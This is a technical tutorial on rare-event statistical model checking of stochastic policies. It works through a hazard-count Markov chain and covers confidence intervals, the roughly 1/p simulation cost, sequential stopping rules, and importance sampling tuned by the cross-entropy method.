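# Rare-event statistical model checking of stochastic policies

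## What does it mean to check a stochastic policy statistically?

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to break a precisely stated requirement. An analyst simulates the system many times, counts the runs that broke the requirement, and uses statistics to bound the error of the estimate. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), the method goes back to papers by Younes and Simmons and by Hérault and colleagues, and researchers have since applied it to hardware, biology and cybersecurity.

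Rare-event statistical model checking deals with requirements that a system violates very rarely, perhaps once in several million runs. Plain simulation then tends to show only successes. Importance sampling avoids this problem by simulating under altered probabilities that make failure common, then correcting for the change. Importance splitting instead copies the runs that come closer to failure.

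### From a policy to a Markov chain

The usual model of an agent acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states after each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is stochastic if it can take different actions in the same state, and deterministic otherwise.

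An MDP alone does not settle how likely anything is, since the outcome depends on the actions. Adding a policy settles it. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the rule for merging the two. To get the probability of moving from state s to state s′, multiply the probability that the policy takes an action by the probability that this action leads to s′, and add up the products over all actions:

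P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

In their small grid example the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from position A to position B with probability 0.2, so the combined move has probability 0.06. Doing this for every pair of states leaves a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends, by fixed probabilities, only on the present one. (This requires that the policy itself look only at the present state. If it has a memory, the memory has to become part of the state.)

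Here is an example small enough to solve by hand. A machine starts with one unresolved hazard around it, and at each step the number of hazards rises or falls by one. The probability of a rise is 0.05 if the machine works slowly and 0.30 if it works fast. The policy picks "slow" with probability 0.8 and "fast" with probability 0.2, so the count rises with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.1 and falls with probability 0.9. The process stops when the count reaches 0, where the machine is clear of hazards, or 8, where it has failed.

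### Turning a requirement into a yes-or-no test

A run is one simulated execution from the start to a stopping point: a list of states, such as 1, 2, 1, 0. To check a requirement by simulation, one needs a version of it that is plainly true or false of such a list. Temporal logic supplies these. A path property, as PRISM's *The P operator* defines it in the manual of that widely used model checker, is a formula that evaluates to true or false for a single path. Three forms cover most practical requirements, each with a limit of t steps:

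- "Eventually" within t steps: the condition holds at least once in that time. Example: the robot reaches its charger within 50 steps.
- "Always" for t steps: the condition holds at every step in that time. Example: the robot touches nothing for 100 steps.
- "Until" within t steps: a second condition comes true in that time, and the first one holds at every step before it does. Example: the battery stays above 10 percent until the robot reaches its charger, which happens within 50 steps.

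A run satisfies the "always" property "no collision within 100 steps" exactly when it does not satisfy the "eventually" property "a collision within 100 steps". A checker can therefore watch the run step by step, stop at the first collision with the verdict "violated", and otherwise stop at step 100 with the verdict "satisfied". Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2013), in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*, write the verdict as a function z that equals 1 for a run with the property and 0 for a run without it. If the property is "a collision within 100 steps", z equals 1 for each run that fails, and the failure probability p is the average of z over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

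Failure in the hazard example is an "until" property with no step limit: the count stays above 0 until it reaches 8. Without a limit, a simulation may run forever unless the simulator recognises when a run can no longer reach the failure state. This isn't a problem here because every run ends at 0 or 8 with probability 1. The average run lasts about 1.25 steps, since nine in ten runs drop to 0 on the first step.

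### The exact answer

A numerical model checker does not simulate at all. It writes down one equation for each state and solves them together. For the hazard count, let hᵢ be the probability of reaching 8 before 0 when the count stands at i. The two ends are known: h₀ = 0 and h₈ = 1. Anywhere in between, the next step leads up with probability 0.1 or down with probability 0.9, so

hᵢ = 0.1 · hᵢ₊₁ + 0.9 · hᵢ₋₁

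Mathematicians know this as the gambler's ruin problem, which Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, states for a gambler who wins or loses a dollar at a time and stops when broke or when holding N dollars. To solve it, split the left side into 0.1 · hᵢ + 0.9 · hᵢ and rearrange, which gives

hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = 9 · (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁)

Each gap between neighbouring values is nine times the gap below it. The lowest gap is h₁ − h₀ = h₁, so the eight gaps are h₁, 9h₁, 81h₁ and so on up to 9⁷h₁. Together they must cover the whole distance from 0 to 1:

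h₁ · (1 + 9 + 9² + … + 9⁷) = h₁ · (9⁸ − 1)/8 = 1

Hence p = h₁ = 8/(9⁸ − 1) = 1/5,380,840, or about 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. One run in 5.4 million fails. The same reasoning gives hᵢ = (9ⁱ − 1)/(9⁸ − 1) for every starting count:

| Hazard count | Probability of reaching 8 before 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1.69 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 1.37 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 0.0123 |
| 7 | 0.111 |

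More than half of p comes from a single path, seven rises in a row, which has probability 0.1⁷ = 10⁻⁷.

The policy takes the fast action only 20 percent of the time, but leaving it out would greatly change the result. If the analyst simplified the policy to its most probable action, "slow", the chance of a rise would drop to 0.05 and the failure probability to about 1.06 × 10⁻⁹, which is some 175 times too low. Gross and Spieker found a more extreme difference with a trained agent for the climbing game Crazy Climber. The collision probability was 0 when the agent followed only its most probable action in each state and 1 when it followed the full stochastic policy.

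Software usually solves such equations by value iteration. It assigns 1 to the failure states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the weighted average of its successors' values. After k passes, a state's value is the probability of failing from there within k steps. For the hazard count at 1, the value stays at 0 for six passes, reaches 10⁻⁷ at the seventh and 1.54 × 10⁻⁷ at the ninth, then rises slowly towards the true p. It is easy to stop too early, and tools described as "exact" have done so. Budde and colleagues note that the common stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results. The remedy is to compute a converging upper bound as well and stop when the lower and upper bounds nearly meet.

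### Why simulate at all

Exact checking has to cover the state space, and state spaces grow fast. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate their model checker Storm on a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A toy version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, while the full game has around 22,500. For a grid world with one agent and two moving obstacles, Gross and Spieker computed a probability of 0.84 that a trained policy collides in fewer than 100 steps. This required a model with 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and building it took nearly all of the 22-minute run. Even these models are small. Twenty independent hazard counts with nine possible values each would make 9²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁹, which is too many for any computer to list.

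A simulator holds one state at a time, so tracking twenty hazard counts instead of one takes only roughly twenty times the work per step. This is why people simulate Markov chains even when they know the probabilities. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, write that the system is usually "known, but too large to handle". Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, sort most tools into numerical and statistical ones, with some hybrids that explore only part of the state space. A few programs offer both methods. In PRISM, the "Verify" command gives the numerical answer and "Simulate" gives the statistical one.

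Simulation also treats the policy as a black box, querying it only for an action in the current state. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes how Gros and colleagues used this in deep statistical model checking, their term for a method in which a trained neural network picks the actions while the checker simulates the MDP. They tried it on a simplified racing task, in which a car must reach the goal without hitting a wall. The checker still needs an executable model of the environment with a probability for every chance event, and a model that leaves some choices open needs further treatment.

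### Confidence intervals and coverage

Simulation gives only an estimate of the true probability. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of a coin that comes up heads in 400 of 1,000 tosses. Its bias is probably near 0.4, and the interval from 0.3 to 0.5 likely contains the true value. A confidence interval is a range computed from the runs by a fixed procedure with a stated confidence level, such as 95 percent. If the whole experiment were repeated many times with fresh runs, a 95 percent procedure should produce an interval containing the true value in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. The share it actually achieves is its coverage. Budde and colleagues call a procedure sound if its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true probability is.

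Many recipes are not sound, and their flaws are severe when failures are rare. For example, the textbook (Wald) interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error estimated from the same runs. With 10,000 runs of the hazard count, about 99.8 percent of experiments have no failures. The observed rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval is the single point 0 and misses the true rate. The interval therefore covers the true rate in only about 0.2 percent of experiments, although its nominal coverage is 95 percent.

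The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the exact binomial distribution of the number of failures in a fixed number of independent runs. With no failures in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0 to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, which contains the true value. Budde and colleagues recommend it, and they also surveyed the default settings of existing tools. When the number of runs was fixed in advance, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities by default. When the user instead asked for a given precision and the tool determined when to stop, only two of ten did.

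The stopping rule is a separate source of error. If an analyst recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stops once it looks narrow enough, its coverage is lower than stated, because the stopping time depends on the data. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and they found the flaw in most published methods for MDPs with unknown probabilities. Their alternative is the confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a single guarantee for the whole series, so the guarantee holds whenever the analyst stops.

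### Absolute and relative error

Sound coverage alone doesn't make an interval useful. Most standard guarantees limit the absolute error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Budde and colleagues calculate that 9,701 runs with Clopper–Pearson are enough to keep this error within 0.01 at 95 percent confidence, whatever the system. For the hazard count, an estimate of 0 is well within that limit, but so is an estimate of 0.001, which is more than 5,000 times too high.

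Whether such a difference matters depends on how often the system runs. At ten million runs a year, the true p means about two failures, while the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, means about 3,700. If the requirement is that p stay below one in a million, we can't tell from the interval whether the policy meets it, because the threshold lies between 0 and 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

The appropriate measure here is relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value p. A relative error of 0.1 means that the estimate typically lands within about 10 percent of p, whether p is a half or a ten-millionth. Jegourel and colleagues show that the relative error for the verdict of a single run is √(p(1 − p))/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. It is 1 for a property that holds half the time and about 2,320 for the hazard count, and averaging over more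 runs reduces it only slowly.

Few practical systems have a formula for the probability like 8/(9⁸ − 1). For the rest, we have to find the probability without a formula and then show that the result is right.

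## Why does plain simulation need about 1/p runs?

Plain simulation runs the system N times, counts the failures K and reports K/N as the estimate of p. Each verdict z equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance is the average of z² minus the square of the average of z, which is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, and dividing the count by N divides its variance by N². So

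variance of K/N = N · p(1 − p)/N² = p(1 − p)/N

relative error of K/N = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p ≈ 1/√(Np)

The product Np is the expected number of failures. For small p, the relative error depends only on Np, and is 1 with one expected failure and 0.1 with a hundred. For the hazard count, where p = 1/5,380,840, one expected failure takes 5.4 million runs and a relative error of 0.1 takes 538 million. Jegourel and colleagues likewise put the number of runs needed for a reasonable estimate at about 100/p.

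With far fewer than 1/p runs, the estimate is nearly always zero. The chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np). For the hazard count, this is 83 percent with a million runs and still 37 percent with 5.4 million. The few experiments of 10,000 runs that do see a failure give an estimate of at least one in 10,000, which is 538 times the true value. *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking* (Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, 2012) gives a more extreme example, with p = 10⁻¹³ and 10¹⁰ runs. More than 999 experiments in 1,000 return 0, and the rest return at least 10⁻¹⁰, a thousand times the true value.

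### Why better statistics do not help

Suppose a second policy fails with probability 2p, twice as often as the first. The probability of seeing no failures in 10,000 runs is 0.998 for the first policy and 0.996 for the second. Both policies therefore almost always produce the same record, 10,000 verdicts of "no failure", and any calculation from that record gives the same estimate for both. No number is within 10 percent of both p and 2p, so the estimate is off by more than 10 percent for at least one of the policies.

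This gives a minimum number of runs. To be right 95 percent of the time for both policies, the analyst needs enough runs that a record with no failures has at most a 5 percent chance under the policy for which the answer given after such a record is wrong. Even if that is the policy with the higher failure rate, this requires (1 − 2p)^N ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ 1.5/p. For the hazard count this is 8 million runs. A Bayesian analyst can draw a more precise conclusion from a record with no failures, but the added precision comes from the prior belief, not the runs.

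Deciding when to stop during the simulation doesn't avoid the need for about 1/p runs either. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) studied stopping rules that must achieve a relative error ε for every value of p. When ε is small, such a rule needs about 1/(ε²p) runs on average as p shrinks. The formula above gives about the same number for a plain average, so these rules save almost no runs.

These limits apply when an analyst uses only the verdict of each run. A run also shows how close it came to the rare event. Of 10,000 runs of the hazard count, about 1,000 reach a count of 2, about 110 reach 3 and about 12 reach 4. Importance splitting uses this information.

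### What a clean record proves

A clean record still rules out large values of p. At 95 percent confidence, the analyst can reject every p that would have made a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The boundary is the solution of (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which is very nearly

p = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

Ten thousand clean runs therefore show that p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and 16 million show that it is below 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, the true value for the hazard count. But a machine with exactly that failure probability fails three times on average in 16 million runs, and has only a 5 percent chance of completing them all without a failure.

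So this kind of proof works in practice for thresholds well above p. For example, certifying that p is below one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure, and the hazard machine has a 57 percent chance of achieving that. If the analyst decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, the test needs 4.74 million runs, and the machine has a 78 percent chance of passing.

### The exact interval when failures do occur

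The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Given K failures in N runs, its upper end is the value of p at which K or fewer failures would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its lower end is the value at which K or more would. Because the interval splits the 5 percent between its two ends, its upper end after N runs with no failures is about 3.7/N rather than 3/N.

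When failures are rare, the width of the interval relative to the estimate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of runs:

| Failures seen | Runs this takes on average, hazard count | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 million | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 54 million | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 100 | 538 million | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 384 | 2.07 billion | 0.90 to 1.11 |

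An interval of plus or minus 10 percent thus requires about 2 billion runs. A run of the hazard count ends after a step or two, so a fast program could finish them all in under an hour. A simulator that needs one second per run would take 65 years.

### Why a bound on absolute error is hopeless here

Several tools choose the number of runs in advance with a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the chance that the estimate misses p by ε or more:

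P(|K/N − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 gives N = 1.84/ε². The formula doesn't contain p, so the user needs to know nothing about the system. Budde and colleagues calculate that it requires 18,445 runs for ε = 0.01, nearly twice as many as Clopper–Pearson.

The Okamoto bound requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. For 10 percent precision on the hazard count, ε = 1.86 × 10⁻⁸ and the bound requires 5.3 × 10¹⁵ runs, about 2.6 million times the 2 billion above. This is because the bound has to hold even for p = ½, where the variance of a verdict is ¼, while the variance for the hazard count is 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. If p falls by a factor of ten, an interval that adapts to p needs ten times as many runs for the same relative precision, while the Okamoto bound needs a hundred times as many.

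Switching to Clopper–Pearson doesn't fix this if the tool still plans for the worst case, which would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ runs. A more basic problem is that the user needs a lower bound on p, the unknown quantity, to turn a relative precision into a value of ε. In *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, Wu and Kawai (2025) give this as the reason the Hoeffding approach does not carry over to relative error.

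### Letting the runs decide when to stop

Wald's sequential probability ratio test can decide whether p lies above or below a threshold without estimating p. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), lists this test with Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding's inequality among the field's usual methods.

The user picks two failure probabilities, one on each side of the threshold, such as 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a threshold of one in a million. After each run, the test divides the probability of the whole record under the low value by its probability under the high value. A run without a failure multiplies this ratio by about 1.000001, and a failure divides it by 3. The test accepts the policy when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20. If the high value is the true one, the ratio has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching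 20 and causing a wrong acceptance. Likewise, if the low value is true, the test wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of the time.

With no failures, the test accepts after 3 million runs, and each failure adds another 1.1 million. The hazard machine passes after about 3.8 million runs on average. The test usually rejects a much worse policy, one that fails once in 100,000 runs, at its third or fourth failure, after a few hundred thousand runs. If the true failure probability lies between the two chosen values, the test may answer either way, and Budde and colleagues count it as sound on the understanding that either answer is acceptable there. A strict threshold still requires many runs. With a threshold of one in a billion and the two values scaled to match, the test would need 3 billion runs without a failure to accept.

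To estimate p itself with a guaranteed relative error, one can fix the number of failures in advance and let the number of runs vary. A policy that fails half as often then automatically gets twice as many runs. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross built a stopping rule on this idea. For a relative precision ε and a permitted error probability δ, the simulation continues until the number of failures reaches

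1 + (1 + ε) · 4(e − 2) · ln(2/δ)/ε²

and the estimate is this target divided by the number of runs. For 10 percent precision at 95 percent confidence the rule stops at the 1,167th failure, which for the hazard count takes 6.3 billion runs on average. Its inventors also proved that no other rule can do better by more than a constant factor. Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, restates their theorem, whose proof uses Wald's test. For rare failures the unavoidable cost is a constant times ln(2/δ)/(ε²p).

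The stopping rule's guarantee is less certain. According to *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007), the published proof has a significant gap that its own argument cannot close. For yes-or-no verdicts, Huber's Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme, which Wu and Kawai also describe, avoids this problem. It gives each run a random duration drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, stops at the k-th failure, and estimates p as k − 1 divided by the total duration. The total duration multiplied by p follows a gamma distribution that depends only on k, so the user can calculate the error probability exactly before the first run, whatever p is. About 385 failures are enough for 10 percent precision at 95 percent confidence. For the hazard count, this means 2.1 billion runs on average, close to the 2 billion in the table.

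### Intervals that rest on the normal approximation

Many tools compute their intervals by assuming that the average of the runs is normally distributed. For the hazard count, that assumption is reasonable only after about ten failures. The textbook interval contains the true p in 63 percent of experiments with 5.4 million runs each, in 80 percent with 16 million and in 93 percent with 54 million.

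Budde and colleagues measured the normal interval's coverage on ordinary models. They took 44 problems from a public benchmark collection, where the quantity to estimate was always an average reward rather than a probability, and repeated an experiment of 1,000 runs 5,000 times on each. The interval's shortfall from its stated 95 percent was mild but statistically significant on 10 of the 44 problems, and its lowest coverage was 90.8 percent. The closely related Student's t interval fell short on 9.

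The Chow–Robbins procedure, which recomputes the normal interval after every run and stops as soon as the interval is narrow enough, did worse. Its coverage fell significantly short on 16 problems and dropped as low as 72.3 percent. Five of the ten tools that choose their own stopping time, including PRISM, used this procedure or its Student's t variant by default. Hoeffding's inequality never fell short, but when it had to reach a given precision, it exceeded a ten-minute limit on 39 of the 44 problems.

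Another experiment comes closer to rare failures, using a small chain whose average reward depends on a branch that only one run in a thousand takes. With 500 runs, the normal interval covered the true value about 39 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 500 runs takes the branch is also 39 percent, so the interval was right only when the rare event occurred. The Chow–Robbins procedure would do far worse on the hazard count. If the first run is clean, the estimated error is zero, so without a required minimum number of runs the procedure stops there and gives an estimate of 0 for p.

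### Watching the interval while the runs come in

The Chow–Robbins recipe is still unsound if Clopper–Pearson replaces the normal interval. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if an analyst keeps recomputing any of the common intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, at a high enough confidence level, then for some values of p, at least one interval will eventually exclude p with probability 1.

The simplest fix is to plan the looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for verifying the optimisations of deep-learning compilers, does this with exact Clopper–Pearson intervals at a fixed list of checkpoints. This makes the intervals moderately wider. With ten checkpoints at 95 percent overall confidence, the upper end after N clean runs is 6.0/N, compared with 3.7/N for a single look.

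Kueffner and colleagues do without checkpoints in their confidence sequences. They modify Wald's ratio: instead of a low value chosen in advance, the numerator uses a prediction of p that the method updates from the earlier runs. The interval consists of all values of p whose ratio has not reached 20. In their tests, which simulated nearly uniform distributions with 2 and with 50 outcomes, the best of these methods lost little precision against a Clopper–Pearson interval computed only once. (Their main application is learning an MDP with unknown probabilities.)

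These intervals handle rare failures less well, because their width depends on the starting prediction. One of the methods starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 16 million runs of the hazard count without a failure, it would give an upper end of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about five times the 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ of a single Clopper–Pearson interval. The guarantee holds for any starting prediction, so the user can instead start from a distribution concentrated around one in a million, which lowers the upper end to 3.6 × 10⁻⁷. If that guess about p is wrong, the interval becomes wider but remains valid.

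## How does importance sampling make failures frequent and still give the right answer?

Importance sampling simulates an altered model and counts each failing run as only a small fraction of a failure. The fraction depends on how much more likely the alteration made that run. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, trace importance sampling to the Manhattan Project, which used it to study materials with the limited computers of the 1940s.

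### The weight of a run

Suppose the original chain moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s → s′), and the altered chain does so with probability Q(s → s′). The probability of a whole run is the product of its step probabilities. The ratio of the run's two probabilities is therefore also a product, with one factor per step:

L(run) = P(s₀ → s₁)/Q(s₀ → s₁) × P(s₁ → s₂)/Q(s₁ → s₂) × …

This is the likelihood ratio L, the weight of the run. The simulator can update it after each step, which takes almost no computation according to *Rare Events for Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2016). The estimate of p is the average of z · L over the altered runs, where z is again 1 for a failing run and 0 otherwise.

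To see why this gives the right answer, take any one run. It turns up in the altered simulation with probability Q(run), and when it does, it contributes z(run) · P(run)/Q(run). The average contribution over all runs is

Σ Q(run) · z(run) · P(run)/Q(run) = Σ z(run) · P(run) = p

The altered probabilities cancel, whatever their values, so the estimator is unbiased. Its expected value equals the true value for any number of runs.

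The cancellation fails if Q(run) is zero for a failing run that is possible in the original model. That run is never sampled, so the estimate omits its share of p. The altered chain must therefore keep every such run possible, though it may rule out runs that don't fail. Suppose an analyst alters the hazard count so that it always rises. Every run then consists of seven rises and has weight 0.1⁷, so every experiment returns exactly 10⁻⁷. Although the experiments agree, their estimate is 46 percent too low because it omits every failing run in which the count falls at some point.

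Computing the weight also requires the original probability of every step, which a black-box simulator may not provide. *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains* (Jegourel, Wang and Sun) extends the method to chains whose probabilities are known only to lie within intervals.

### The hazard count with its probabilities swapped

Importance sampling can swap the original probabilities, so that the hazard count rises with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. Each rise then multiplies the run's weight by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each fall multiplies it by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A failing run climbs from 1 to 8, so it has exactly seven more rises than falls, whatever path it takes. Every failing run therefore has the same weight, 9⁻⁷, or about 2.09 × 10⁻⁷.

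By the gambler's ruin formula, about 89 percent of the altered runs fail (8/9, to seven decimal places). Multiplying 8/9 by 9⁻⁷ gives 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, the correct value of p. Only the share of runs that fail varies by chance, and the relative error after N runs is √(1/(8N)). Reaching a relative error of 0.1 takes about 13 runs, compared with 538 million for plain simulation. The altered runs are longer, averaging 7.6 steps instead of 1.25, so the total number of simulated steps falls by a factor of nearly seven million.

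The same calculation works for any altered chain. The average of (z · L)² over altered runs is Σ z · P · L, which is p times the average weight of failing runs, taken in the proportions in which the original model produces them. So

runs needed for relative error 0.1 = 100 × (average weight of failing runs / p − 1)

For the swapped chain, the ratio in brackets is 9/8, which gives 12.5 runs. Other choices for the probability of a rise do worse:

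| Probability of a rise in the altered chain | Runs that fail | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the original) | 1 in 5.4 million | 538 million |
| 0.3 | 1 in 658 | 169,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8 | 4,400 |
| 0.9 | 8 in 9 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 98 in 99 | no number (infinite variance) |

Even tossing a fair coin at each step removes nearly all of the computation. If the probability of rising is set to 0.99, almost every run fails, but the method breaks down. Falls are so rare in the altered chain that each extra fall, with the rise that makes up for it, multiplies a run's weight by about nine. In the original model, long failing runs become only about three times rarer with each extra fall, so their average weight there is infinite. This is why Jégourel and colleagues require an altered model to produce failing runs in nearly the same proportions as the original, as well as making failures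 frequent. Otherwise, the estimate can be badly wrong even when its estimated error is small.

An analyst can reach the row for 0.3 by changing only the policy, since the fast action raises the count with probability 0.3. But if the simulator records actions as part of the run, a policy that always chooses "fast" makes every run with a slow step impossible, and the weighted average settles at about 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is 63 times too low. The analyst can avoid this by giving "slow" some probability, or by computing the weights from the merged chain, with factors of 0.1/0.3 for a rise and 0.9/0.7 for a fall. In the merged chain a run is only a sequence of counts, and the fast action can produce every such sequence.

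### The ideal altered chain

Some altered chain must be the best one, and it has a simple formula. Let h(s) be the probability of failing from state s, like the hᵢ of the hazard count. Ridder (2010), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, gives the ideal transition probabilities as

Q(s → s′) = P(s → s′) · h(s′)/h(s)

These add up to 1 in every state, because h(s) is the average of h over the next states, which is the equation that a numerical model checker solves. Along a run, each h appears once on top and once underneath, so all of them cancel except the last and the first. The last is 1, since the run ends in failure, and the first is p. Hence Q(run) = P(run)/p, and every run has weight exactly p. No run can end safely, because h is zero in the safe states. A single run gives the answer, with no variance at all, which is why this is known as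 the zero-variance measure. (If the property has a step limit, h also depends on the steps remaining, so the state must include a clock.)

For the hazard count, the ideal chain rises with probability 1 from a count of 1, 0.91 from 2, 0.901 from 3 and almost exactly 0.9 from 4 upward. The swapped chain is almost ideal, and differs mainly at a count of 1, where it falls to 0 one time in ten. If we make the count always rise from 1 and keep the probability of rising at 0.9 everywhere else, a single run has a relative error of 3.7 percent.

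Nobody can use the formula directly, because it contains the unknown p, and anyone who already knew h would have no need to simulate. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) notes more generally that the ideal measure for a nonnegative quantity depends on the average the analyst wants to estimate.

The formula is still useful because a rough guess at h is often good enough. Only the ratios h(s′)/h(s) matter, so a constant-factor error in the guess has no effect. Suppose an analyst guesses that each additional hazard makes failure nine times as likely, so that h is proportional to 9ⁱ. The formula then gives a rise probability of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and a fall probability of 0.9/9 = 0.1, which are the probabilities of the swapped chain. One run in nine still ends safely because the guess is wrong at i = 0, where the true h is zero.

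*Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting* (L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, 2008) follows this approach, replacing h with an approximation that is either fixed in advance or learned during the simulation. The paper contrasts this with failure biasing, an older method that makes component failures more likely without trying to approximate the ideal chain. Researchers who simulate molecules call h the committor function, and *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) trains a neural network to approximate it.

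### Fitting the altered model to failing runs

The cross-entropy method searches a family of altered chains for the one closest to the zero-variance measure. It measures distance by the average of log(ideal probability/altered probability) over failing runs. The ideal probabilities don't depend on the choice of chain, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising

Σ z(run) · P(run) · log Q(run)

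The method uses an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to find the chain under which the original model's failing runs are most probable. It can't compute the required sum over all runs, so it estimates the sum by simulating under the current altered chain and weighting each failing run by L. The fitted chain then generates the next batch of runs, and the procedure repeats.

If every transition has its own parameter, the new probability of moving from s to s′ is the weighted number of times failing runs made this move, divided by the weighted number of times they left s. Ridder proves that using exact averages instead of simulated ones gives the zero-variance chain. Ridder's experiment uses a queue that behaves like the hazard count, with a rise probability of 0.44. A run fails if the queue reaches length n before it empties. Ridder increased n from 10 to 250, and at n = 250 the failure probability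 is around 10⁻²⁵. After ten updates from uniform probabilities, each estimate used only 1,000 runs, and Ridder interprets the measured relative errors as bounded as n grows.

However, a small cross-entropy does not guarantee a small variance. The hazard chain that rises with probability 0.99 has infinite variance, even though its distance from the ideal is only about 1.0, compared with 0.12 for the swapped chain.

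### One parameter per command

A parameter for every transition is out of the question for a system like the twenty independent hazard counts, with 10¹⁹ states. But people write such models as short programs, usually as a list of guarded commands. A guarded command has a condition under which it applies, a rate that determines how likely it is to fire, and a change that it makes to the state. Jégourel and colleagues give each command one positive multiplier λ and leave the rest of the model alone. In a state where several commands apply, command k fires with probability

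λₖ · rateₖ / (sum of λ · rate over all commands that apply)

All multipliers start at 1 in the original model, and only their ratios matter. Because the multipliers are positive, every possible run stays possible. The hazard count needs two commands, "rise" and "fall". Giving them multipliers of 81 and 1, respectively, produces the swapped chain.

The cross-entropy fit leads to an update that they apply after each batch of runs. It amounts to this:

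new λₖ = old λₖ × (times command k fired) / (times it was expected to fire)

A command's multiplier goes up if failing runs use the command more often than expected. The expected count depends on the current multipliers and the states that those runs visited. Both the actual and expected counts include only failing runs and use their weights.

Jégourel and colleagues prove that the best set of multipliers is unique up to a common factor. They also prove that if the updates converge, they converge to this optimum, but not that the updates do converge. It is easy to show that an update never lowers the objective on a fixed set of runs, because a logarithm lies below its tangent lines. This argument doesn't cover the algorithm itself, which draws new runs for every update.

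The update also needs at least one failing run. Batches from the original hazard count almost never contain one, so the algorithm can't start there. Jégourel and colleagues try random multipliers until a run fails. Legay and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly at random at first among the commands that apply in each state, which for the hazard count is the fair coin. About 125 of 1,000 runs then fail, and their weighted share of rises is about 0.915. The rates here are the same in every state, so one update is enough, and the resulting chain again needs about 13 runs for a relative error of 10 percent. *Command-based importance sampling for statistical model checking* (Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2016), the journal version of the work, adds simple algorithms for constructing the initial distribution.

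Another problem is that a command that matters may, by chance, not fire in any failing run of a batch. The formula would then set its multiplier to zero, and the command could never fire again. Jégourel and colleagues instead halve the multiplier of any unseen command, which is known as smoothing. If the command plays no part in failure, its multiplier shrinks towards zero over the following batches.

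### What the experiments found

Their repair model has six types of component, with three to seven components of each type. Components fail at rates of 0.001 to 0.005 and are repaired at rates of 1 to 2. The property is that all components of some type are down at once before the system returns to full working order. The model has 40,320 states but only twelve commands, one for failure and one for repair of each type. With 10,000 runs per update, the average of all but the first two estimates was 1.7 percent below the exact value that PRISM computed. The variance was more than 10⁵ times smaller than that of plain simulation, which reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by about the same factor. The algorithm made repairs much rarer but did not suppress all of them, because some typical failing runs include a repair.

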